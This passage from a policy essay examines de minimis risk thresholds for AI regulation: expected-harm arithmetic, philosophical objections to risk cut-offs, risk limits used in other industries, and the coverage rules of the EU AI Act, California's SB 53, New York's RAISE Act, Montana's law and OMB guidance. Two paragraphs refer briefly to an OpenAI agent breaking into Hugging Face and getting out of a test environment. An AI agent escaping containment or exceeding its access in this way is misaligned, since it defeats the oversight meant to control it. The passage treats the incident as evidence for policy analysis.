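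Expected harm can also be high when no single error is severe. If the bookkeeping product had 10 million customers, its expected harm would be $500 million a year, five times that of the frontier model, yet no single error would cost more than $5,000. A law about catastrophes can probably leave such a product to consumer law. But a faulty update might hit every customer at once and do $50 billion of damage in a week, and the regulator has to decide whether that counts as one event.

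If the developer of the internal model puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in a billion, the model is exempt under both cut-offs that use probability, and outsiders can hardly check the figure. A severity cut-off requires only a judgment of what the model could do, which someone can test. Its weakness is that a dangerous model stays covered even if excellent safeguards make disaster unlikely.

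Risks described as "one in a million" can differ greatly in how many deaths they are expected to cause. If each of 100 people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected number of deaths is 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that kills a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten million times as many.

### Small risks that add up

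Suppose each of 10,000 AI deployments has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 percent. It rises to nearly 10 percent over ten years and about 50 percent over 70 years.

Many deployments run on the same few models, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. If 10,000 deployments each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the expected number of disasters is 0.01 a year, whether or not the failures are independent. But if one hidden flaw would make them all fail together, the yearly chance of any disaster could be as low as one in a million, and the flaw would cause 10,000 disasters at once.

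Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, warned that the level of risk a regulator nominally ignores can differ greatly from the level it actually ignores. In the AI example, the nominal level is one in a million and the actual level is one in 100. Mumpower thought a de minimis strategy would usually do good or at least no harm, but wanted regulators to judge it across the whole portfolio of risks.

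One remedy is to cap the total risk and divide it among the sources. American rocket-launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). To hold 10,000 AI deployments to a combined risk of one in a million, a regulator would have to hold each to one in ten billion. Unlike the launch regulators, it wouldn't know how many sources of risk there will be next year. If the number grew to 100,000, every limit would have to fall tenfold, and previously exempt systems would lose their exemptions without having changed.

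The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) offers a different remedy. In his example, someone who repeatedly receives the same tiny chance of a huge benefit loses out by dismissing it each time. Pruss would ignore tiny probabilities only when choosing a whole policy, so that a chance that comes up often enough gets counted. This suits regulation fairly well, because an agency usually exempts a category and can estimate the risk from everything in it. It works less well when a risk is spread over several categories that each look harmless.

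### Arguments against any cut-off

Peterson rejected three ways of setting the threshold below which a risk can be ignored, for reasons that Lundgren and Stefánsson review. One is to ignore any man-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon gas in houses, are serious, and many man-made risks have no natural counterpart. The risk of an AI agent escaping its developer's control surely has none.

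Another approach is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Peterson answers with an example from Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, the first from almost zero, the second from 1 percent and the third from 10 percent. Doctors could identify the victims of the first substance. They could detect the extra deaths from the second only statistically, and they could not distinguish those from the third from ordinary variation. Yet all three kill the same number of people. A rule based on detection would most readily exempt the risk of AI assisting crimes that are already common, such as fraud, because nobody would notice a few thousand more cases.

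The last approach is to set a numerical threshold. Peterson asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. He concludes that the threshold exists but is vague, much as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't. This vagueness is a weak objection to a legal cut-off. Legislatures set voting ages and speed limits that are just as arbitrary at the margin, because people need clear rules.

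Lundgren and Stefánsson think that even a vague limit has to vary with the number of people at risk. Peterson treats a lifetime risk of one in a trillion as clearly negligible. In an imaginary world of 10^20 people, that risk would be expected to kill 100 million. From this they build a dilemma:

1. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how many people bear it.
2. A regulator must therefore judge the risk either group by group or for the whole population over time.
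3. Group by group, it may ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone, and a near-certain death is not trivial.
4. For the whole population over time, it would have to predict every future product and how they will combine, which no real regulator can do.
5. So a de minimis cut-off either ignores what it shouldn't or is unusable.

The third step can be checked with arithmetic. If a product gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of death and a regulator looks at groups of 1,000, the expected number of deaths in each group is 0.001. Across 10 million users, or 10,000 groups, the expected number is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000.

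The fourth step seems to prove too much, because cost-benefit analysis also depends on guesses about future products, and nobody gives it up for that reason. An agency could make a rough estimate of the total and revise it. But Lundgren and Stefánsson could fairly answer that the main attraction of a de minimis cut-off is that it saves work, and that it saves little if the agency must estimate the whole population's risk before ignoring any part of it. Terje Aven and a co-author, Seif, defended the principle as useful in practice when combined with attention to how much is known, but small risks still add up even when a great deal is known about each one. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

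Their other objection applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are equally good and cost the same, but one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the cut-off, the rule ranks the paints as equal, though the committee should obviously buy the safer one. Similarly, a developer should use a free software filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, even if the risk is below the cut-off. A regulator can exempt a developer from expensive tests and still require precautions that cost nothing.

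The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, starts from how an official with unlimited powers of calculation would choose. On the view he examines most closely, the official should pick the policy with the highest expected social welfare. To value a policy, the official takes any outcome that worries people, such as an attack, and adds two products. If *p* is the probability of the attack under the policy, the value is

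*p* × (expected welfare if the attack happens) + (1 − *p*) × (expected welfare if it doesn't).

As *p* falls from two in a million to one in a million, the attack counts half as much, and it keeps counting for something until *p* reaches zero. Any rule that ignores the attack below a cutoff above zero will therefore recommend a worse policy in at least some situations, and an official who can calculate without effort has no reason to accept that.

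Adler finds no better support for cut-offs in theories of rights. If someone exposes another person to a bomb for thrills and it explodes, the victim has been wronged, even if the chance of an explosion was only one in ten million. Ordinary risks, such as driving to work, are excusable because they bring benefits. On this view, a developer that takes a one-in-a-million risk with other people's lives needs a reason beyond the risk being small.

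Adler thinks any good defense of cut-offs must rest on the fact that real officials have limited time. But to find out whether a cut-off saves enough time to justify the worse decisions it may cause, an official would have to know what the full calculation recommends, which means doing the calculation the cut-off was supposed to avoid.

Suppose an agency must assess 10,000 AI systems. Full reviews would cost $200,000 each, or $2 billion in total. Screening every system with a $1,000 questionnaire and fully reviewing only the 100 it flags would cost $30 million. Now suppose the questionnaire misses one model with an expected harm of $100 million a year, which a review would have halved. The added harm is $50 million a year, so the questionnaire is still worthwhile because it saves nearly $2 billion. But if the missed model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of enabling the trillion-dollar attack,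 the added harm would be $5 billion a year, far more than the savings. The agency can't make this calculation in advance because it doesn't know what the questionnaire will miss.

The agency can learn about the systems it exempts by fully reviewing a random sample of them. If it reviews 300 and finds no dangerous capability, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of exempt systems have one. That is reassuring for most purposes, but nearly a hundred of the 9,900 exempt systems could still be dangerous, so a sample is a poor defense when a single miss could be catastrophic.

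### Describing a risk until it disappears

Philosophers who favor a probability cut-off often want to keep far-fetched threats of enormous harm from controlling every decision, as in the puzzle called Pascal's mugging. The simplest proposal is to ignore every outcome below the cut-off and calculate expected value from the rest. Martin Smith explains why this fails in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022).

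A man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. He may ignore any danger with a probability below one in 15,000. If he treats asbestos dust as a single danger, its probability is above the cut-off and he has to take it seriously. If he treats blue dust and brown dust as separate dangers, each has a probability of one in 20,000, and he may ignore both.

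A developer could split up a frontier model's risk in the same way. If the model had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of enabling a catastrophic attack, the developer could divide that risk into 200 equally likely scenarios by target (such as water, power, hospitals or banks), method and type of attacker. Each scenario would have a yearly probability of one in two million and would pass a one-in-a-million test, although the model would be just as dangerous. A cut-off on expected harm would have the same defect, because $100 million of expected harm divided among 200 scenarios is $500,000 each. A cut-off on severity would be harder to evade, because an attack on a water system is just as destructive when it is listed separately, though the developer might still try to list its victims one at a time.

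One reply is to require a particular level of detail. Smith considers always using the finest, because a more detailed description contains more information. But if outcomes are described finely enough, all of them fall below the cut-off, including the harmless ones, and there is nothing left to calculate with. Drilling into a wall, for example, could release millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete. Another philosopher, Lee-Stronach, suggests ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. That always leaves something to calculate with, but the rule ignores nothing if the outcomes are split into equally unlikely pieces, because none is then much less likely than another.

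The essay *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* discusses a more promising approach, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends, provided that their probabilities are tiny. Blue and brown asbestos dust are equally bad, so they sit next to each other in the ranking and the man has to count them together. According to the essay, this method probably would not dismiss human extinction in the near future even if its probability were tiny, as long as even worse outcomes were likely enough. This may not reassure a regulator, because tail discounting would still ignore a catastrophe that really is the worst thing that could happen if its total probability is below the cut-off.

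Regulators can ask developers for the combined chance of all events at least as bad as a stated harm, such as 1,000 deaths. This prevents a developer from making a risk look small enough to ignore by splitting it into many less likely scenarios. Whether the combined chance is low enough to ignore is a separate decision.

Smith himself would use abnormality rather than probability to decide which risks can be ignored. A short drive to a pharmacy could kill someone, but only if something went wrong that would call for an explanation, such as a brake failure. If someone instead put one bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, chose a revolver at random and fired it at an innocent person, the chance of death might be lower than on the drive. Yet nobody should ignore that risk, because drawing the loaded revolver would be no more abnormal than drawing any other. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023)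 gave three arguments against this theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*. Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers them and suggests modifications.

The distinction may be a problem for AI developers because language models usually generate text by choosing partly at random from a range of likely continuations. If one answer in a billion gives an attacker real help, the model can produce it while working normally, and the user's situation looks more like the revolvers than the drive. Under Smith's test, the developer would then have no right to ignore the risk, however small.

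### Limits in other industries

Many regulators have set numerical limits anyway. Some limits apply to the risk to one person and others to the chance of an accident. Most of the American figures below come from Adler's survey, and the aviation, British and Swiss figures come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Regulator and subject | Limit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollutants | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | Added cancer risk to the most exposed person |
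| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | About 1 in 1,000 over a working life | Added cancer risk to a worker |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor accidents | About 1 in 2 million a year | Risk of prompt death to an average person living near a plant |
| British nuclear regulator | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Risk of death to a member of the public |
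| US aviation regulator | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing |
| Swiss environment office, fixed installations and tunnels | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people |

Agencies use these figures differently. If a risk exceeds one in a million, the EPA must consider tightening standards that it originally based on available technology. OSHA will not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk is substantially below one in a thousand. The nuclear commission uses its figure as a goal, which it derived by allowing reactors to add no more than a tenth of one percent to the risk of fatal accidents that Americans already face.

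British regulators class risks as unacceptable, tolerable or negligible. EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* (2002) reported on the document in which the country's workplace-safety agency set out this approach. If a risk is in the tolerable band, a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics complain that this is vague and discourages innovation, but it gives regulators something sensible to require even when they can place a risk only roughly.

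These limits also use different units. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread over 70 years, is about one in 70 million a year. Britain's "broadly acceptable" limit of one in a million *a year* therefore allows about 70 times as much risk as the EPA's trigger. A passenger who flies 100 hours a year would face an annual risk of about one in ten million from a failure that occurs once in a billion flight hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

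Limits on individual risk work badly for catastrophes. An event with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a billion people accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year. Yet if the victims could be anyone among eight billion, each person's risk is one in eight million a year, well within Britain's lowest band. British regulators chose their threshold with the neighbors of a nuclear plant in mind, and it makes sense for that purpose. An AI regulator that copied it would exempt even an event that would kill everyone on Earth, as long as its yearly chance was below one in a million.

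Limits on the chance of a large accident avoid this, but regulators set them at very different levels. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the loosest of these limits allows only 0.001 expected deaths a year. For an event that kills a billion people, the same expected number would require a chance of one in a trillion a year. Nobody could show that a frontier model meets such a limit, because a language model has no separate parts whose failure rates can be measured and combined. Aircraft engineers can argue for one in a billion by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts. Three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

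### Risk thresholds for frontier models

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a less direct use for numerical limits. They define a risk threshold as how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable, and a capability threshold as what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds, but none appeared to have said what level of risk those thresholds were meant to achieve.

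Under the proposal, a developer or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then maps the ways a model could contribute to the harm and estimates the probabilities along each path. It uses these estimates to set a capability threshold, the level of capability above which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate an increase of one in 100,000 in the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. It believes that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. An AI model can then add at most one in a million to each group's chance, which would double it. The capability threshold is therefore the level of scientific help that would double a group's chance of success, and testers can try to measure that help directly. But if 100 groups are trying, the model can add at most one in ten million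 to each group's chance, so help that raised that chance by 10 percent would reach the limit. The developer is unlikely to know how many groups there are, and the intelligence agencies that might have some idea don't know how capable the model is.

This sensitivity is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable because there is little data on past incidents and a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Capability tests are much less uncertain. A developer might therefore keep a capability threshold where it is, despite an alarming risk estimate, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings large benefits. Crossing a risk threshold might still oblige the company, for example, to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission more outside tests.

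Their assessment dates from 2024, and the record of incidents has grown since then. The break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent is the sort of evidence they hoped regulators would collect. It can help estimate how often agents get out of a test environment. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of an attack that kills thousands, which has to come from models and expert judgment. If experts break such an attack into five stages and overestimate each probability by a factor of three, the final figure is 243 times too high, and they could as easily underestimate it by the same amount.

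A numerical threshold set in advance is still useful because it makes it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the estimate was acceptable all along. It also helps a company compare dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. But it gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or make their own, or require separate outside experts to estimate each stage of an attack without producing the total.

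In practice, a capability threshold also serves as a de minimis exemption, because a model below it doesn't need the extra safeguards. It is closer to a cut-off on severity than on probability, because it depends on what a model could help someone do. The developer needs hardly any testing to show that the bookkeeping assistant falls below it. The public and internal models both need tests, which the developer can run before anyone outside the company has access. Koessler and colleagues criticize companies for asking only whether a capability could cause disaster and not how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

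If a regulator uses probabilities, it must also decide how to measure a model's contribution to risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the absolute increase in risk that a model causes, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. The regulator must then choose a starting point for measuring the increase. If each of ten developers may assume that its nine rivals will release similar models anyway, each can say that its own release adds almost nothing, and all ten fall below the cut-off. The regulator can prevent this by measuring from the risk that existed before any of the ten models came out.

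## Proportionality and the thresholds in AI laws

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have based the thresholds in their frontier AI laws on quantities that a company can look up, such as the computation used to train a model or last year's revenue. None of the main laws sets a numerical limit on risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. Lawmakers usually defend their thresholds as proportionate, which in ordinary speech means little more than that the burden matches the danger, but in EU law proportionality is a test that judges apply, and a measure that fails it is invalid.

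### The EU proportionality test

Under the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. The EU's Court of Justice applied the principle in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Judges work through four questions in order:

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
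2. Is it suitable, meaning that it can actually advance that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would a less burdensome measure achieve the aim equally well?
4. Even if it is necessary, are its disadvantages out of proportion to the aim?

Suppose the EU required every AI product to undergo a $200,000 test for dangerous biological knowledge. The aim is legitimate and the test can advance it. But the rule fails at the third question for the bookkeeping assistant, because a rule limited to highly capable models would protect the public just as well. The developer of the public frontier model might argue that it should only have to publish a safety policy, which would be cheaper. But a published policy doesn't reveal a dangerous capability, so it is not an equally effective alternative. The judges would then consider whether $200,000 was excessive for that developer, which it plainly isn't.

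Judges applying the proportionality test never have to add up the benefits in money. In the earlier hypothetical example, halving the chance of a trillion-dollar attack was worth $50 million a year. If the only safety test that could halve it cost $60 million a year, a rule requiring that test would fail a strict cost-benefit test by $10 million. The rule would probably pass the proportionality test, since no gentler measure would work as well and $60 million is hardly out of proportion to the aim.

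A rule can also pass a simple cost-benefit test but fail the test of necessity. This would happen if the test it requires cost $20 million and brought benefits of $50 million, but a $5 million test worked equally well. A careful economist would catch the waste by comparing the two options, but a statute that requires only that benefits exceed costs would not force anyone to make that comparison.

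EU lawmakers win most of these cases. The challengers in *Fedesa* argued that the hormones were safe and that information would calm worried consumers. The court upheld the ban because lawmakers had wide discretion in farm policy, so judges could step in only if a measure was "manifestly inappropriate." Judges are stricter when a law interferes with fundamental rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down a law that made telecom companies store records of nearly everyone's calls and messages, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. An EU rule that made AI developers keep every user's conversations would face the stricter review, while a duty to test large models would probably face the more lenient one.

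### A looser test in California and a stricter one in Montana

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a tough frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned a group of experts to advise on what should follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, meant to reduce "material risks" while respecting the importance of innovation. This is proportionality in the everyday sense, because it sets out no sequence of questions and nobody could use it to strike down a law.

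The report's idea of proportionality also leaves lawmakers a great deal of room. California's next bill, SB 53, set out to implement the report. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025), its sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Either version could be called proportionate in the report's sense.

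Montana went much further in the other direction in April 2025, when it became the first state to enact a Right to Compute Act, according to the advocacy group State Policy Network. Section 2-10-204 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute* (2025), requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest."

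The companion section, *2-10-203. Definitions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), makes this test harder to satisfy. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centers. The list does not mention catastrophic misuse, but it is open-ended, and preventing a biological attack would surely qualify.

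The word "demonstrably" would be harder to satisfy. Suppose Montana required a license to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU test, the state could probably rely on the judgment of reputable scientists that such models might be dangerous. Under Montana's own test, it would have to demonstrate that licensing was necessary, and it might be unable to say whether the yearly chance of an attack was one in 10,000 or one in a million. If it succeeded, the size of the burden would not matter, because the Montana test has no final step for deciding whether a burden is excessive.

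The test might not apply to a law that only required developers to publish their safety policies, because the Act covers government actions that restrict the use of computing resources, and a publication requirement does not restrict that use. The Act also binds only state and local government, not Congress, and a later Montana legislature can repeal it.

Supporters want the same rule elsewhere. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, told New Hampshire legislators that a similar bill would set a "strict scrutiny standard," American courts' term for their most demanding constitutional review. The bill did not become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists it as sent for interim study. State Policy Network argues that people lose no protection under such acts because illegal behavior remains illegal. That argument works reasonably well for fraud, which prosecutors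 can punish afterward, but less well for an attack that kills thousands.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. It requires testing, records and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or grading exams. Companies that offer chatbots or deepfake tools mainly have to make clear that AI is involved. The Act places almost no requirements on most other software, including the bookkeeping assistant.

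Article 6(3) is the closest thing in the EU AI Act to a de minimis exemption. It exempts a system in a high-risk field from the high-risk requirements if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because its role is minor. The system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, flag departures from past decisions for a person to review, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts job applications by language would qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasoning before selling it.

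Montana's definitions contain a nearly identical list of minor tasks. The state uses the list to exclude systems from "critical artificial intelligence," a category in its regulation of critical infrastructure. It also excludes any general question-answering system whose acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. Almost every public chatbot has such a policy, so this exclusion has little to do with what the model can do.

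Companies have had few chances to test Article 6(3). The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products such as toys. The first delay in effect exempts every hiring system from these duties for 16 months, however risky the system is.

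The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and their providers have had duties since August 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, the provider of a model trained with about 10^23 operations has basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. At 10^25, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

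The European Commission, the EU's executive body, presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. A company whose very large training run produced a mediocre model would have the best case. The provider must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission is unconvinced, the full duties apply.

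As in *Alabama Power*, whoever wants the exemption has to justify it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that passing 10^25 is enough for systemic-risk status in the EU but not required. The Commission may also designate a smaller model after considering factors such as its benchmark results, the size and quality of its training data and its number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

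### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by labeling part of the training as fine-tuning.

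Smaller frontier developers still have some duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a transparency report, incident reports and protections for whistleblowers among the duties of every frontier developer. Only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. This is a sensible way to use revenue, since it reduces what a small company must do without exempting it from disclosure. But because investment does not count as revenue, a start-up could raise billions of dollars, train one of the most capable models in the world and still not have to publish a framework.

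SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the injury wording, which commentators often shorten to "50 deaths." Unlike the thresholds for computation and revenue, these figures determine which dangers a covered company must study, so predicting only 49 victims would not exempt a company from the law. The incident must also happen in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A faulty update to bookkeeping software would therefore not count, even if it cost customers $50 billion.

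New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In its final form, it sets the same thresholds as California's law for compute (10^26 operations), revenue ($500 million), casualties, and damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the act's text nearly identical to California's, except that fines for repeat violations reach $3 million in New York and $1 million in California.

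Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same casualty and damage thresholds but also requires third-party evaluation. CSIS describes how lawmakers added that requirement to California's bill and later removed it, and how New York's bill dropped it after fierce opposition. Whom the law covers therefore matters more in Illinois, because covered developers must pay for an outside evaluation as well as publish documents.

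### AI inside federal agencies

The federal government applies safeguards to its own AI according to how the AI is used. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency could use a frontier model to draft a press release without these safeguards. If it used the same model to decide who receives disability benefits, it would have to test the model before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the model continually, ensure human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

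An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system only after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB, reassess it every year and publish a summary.

The definition of high-impact AI serves as a de minimis exemption because it excludes uses that matter too little to bother with. The waiver lets an official weigh burdens for a use that does matter, without having to find that the risk is trivial. *Alabama Power* separated these two powers, and the memorandum is right to do the same, though "unacceptable impediment" gives officials a lot of latitude.

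### The three invented systems under these laws

Suppose that the public and internal models each took more than 10^26 operations to train and that their developers each earned more than $500 million last year.

| System | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping assistant | Almost no duties | Not covered | Not high-impact if an agency uses it only to draft entries |
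| Public frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk; full duties unless the provider rebuts this | Full duties | Depends on how an agency uses it |
| Internal model | Largely outside until the developer puts it on the market | Covered, with duties on risks from internal use | Not covered unless an agency uses it |

All of these laws leave the bookkeeping firm alone, even if it builds its product on a large developer's model, because it did not train that model. In Europe, however, the firm would have a high-risk system if it used its receipts to score the creditworthiness of individual shopkeepers, even though the model would be the same.

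California covers internal models more fully than the EU does, which is surprising because the EU generally regulates more. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly once a provider places a model on the EU market. A model that a developer uses only for its own research would probably fall outside these duties, although using it to run a service for European customers could trigger them. California's rules cover a developer once it begins training, and large developers must normally send the state a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. This is an advantage of California's approach, since the break-in at Hugging Face began with an unreleased model.

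### What training computation measures

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes computation as a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. Computation is a convenient measure because a developer knows early which duties to plan for and a judge can settle most disputes with a number, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a model is dangerous.

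Few models exceed the highest compute thresholds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, was tracking three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, about 18 models were in the EU's top tier, which starts at 10^25, and only the first three, from two companies, exceeded California's threshold of 10^26.

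The real numbers are probably higher, because Epoch can count only the models it tracks, and developers often keep secret how much computation they use. Mythos Preview, which had alarmed federal officials a month earlier, was not among the three, though that may be only because outsiders could not estimate the computation used to train it. Even so, its absence shows how little outsiders can learn from a public list about who is covered.

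*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no regime in which regulators have an independent technical means of checking that a developer's compute figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant training run. The convenience of using compute as a threshold therefore depends on developers reporting it honestly.

#### Harmless models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training computation at about six months. At that rate, the computation grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest model today will by then cover models trained with a tenth as much computation as the largest.

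Whether a law should still cover models that are no longer at the frontier depends on the law's purpose. A model does not become safer because a rival releases a better one, and if it could help someone make a pathogen last year, it probably still can. But if years of use show that models trained with 10^26 operations cause no serious harm, a law that still covers them wastes effort. CSIS suggests that regulators might then raise the threshold to 10^27.

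Some lawmakers have added a second condition to try to prevent overreach. The first version of SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 operations or models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as those trained at that level in 2024. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* shows that an “or” condition adds efficient models that would otherwise fall below the threshold, while an “and” condition removes models as computing gets cheaper. If a training run costs $120 million today and prices fall by half, the same run will cost $60 million and the model will be exempt, even though its abilities are the same.

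#### Dangerous models below it

Safety advocates worry more about models below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a company can also make use of someone else's computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model do more computation when it answers.

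Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at a claimed cost of $6 million, though CSIS notes that the experiments leading up to it apparently cost far more. An early version of the RAISE Act had a clause for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. Legislators removed it, and CSIS thinks they probably realized that a clause about one technique would not cover the next one. The Carnegie Endowment observed in October that SB 53 did not cover DeepSeek's models, even though the federal center that evaluates AI had found weaknesses in them.

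Computation at run time is harder for these laws to deal with, because it doesn't count toward the training total. A model can work on a problem for longer, or produce 1,000 answers and choose the best. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations, a thousand times as much is 10^18, which would be only one hundred-millionth of California's threshold even if it counted. *Beyond Training* compared existing regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training computation and none on computation at run time. A model could therefore be harmless enough when its developer measures it but considerably more capable when a determined user pays for longer runs.

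The thresholds also miss narrow models, such as the drug-discovery system that generated candidate chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models and has no such threshold.

One reason Governor Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 was that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

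Governor Newsom's decisions to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53 may be consistent. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report, so the burden on a company covered by mistake is much smaller. But lighter duties don't reduce the risk from a dangerous model that the law misses. They also weaken the case for thresholds as high as 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, since the main reason for such thresholds is to spare companies a heavy burden.

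### Other ways to decide who is covered

#### Capability triggers

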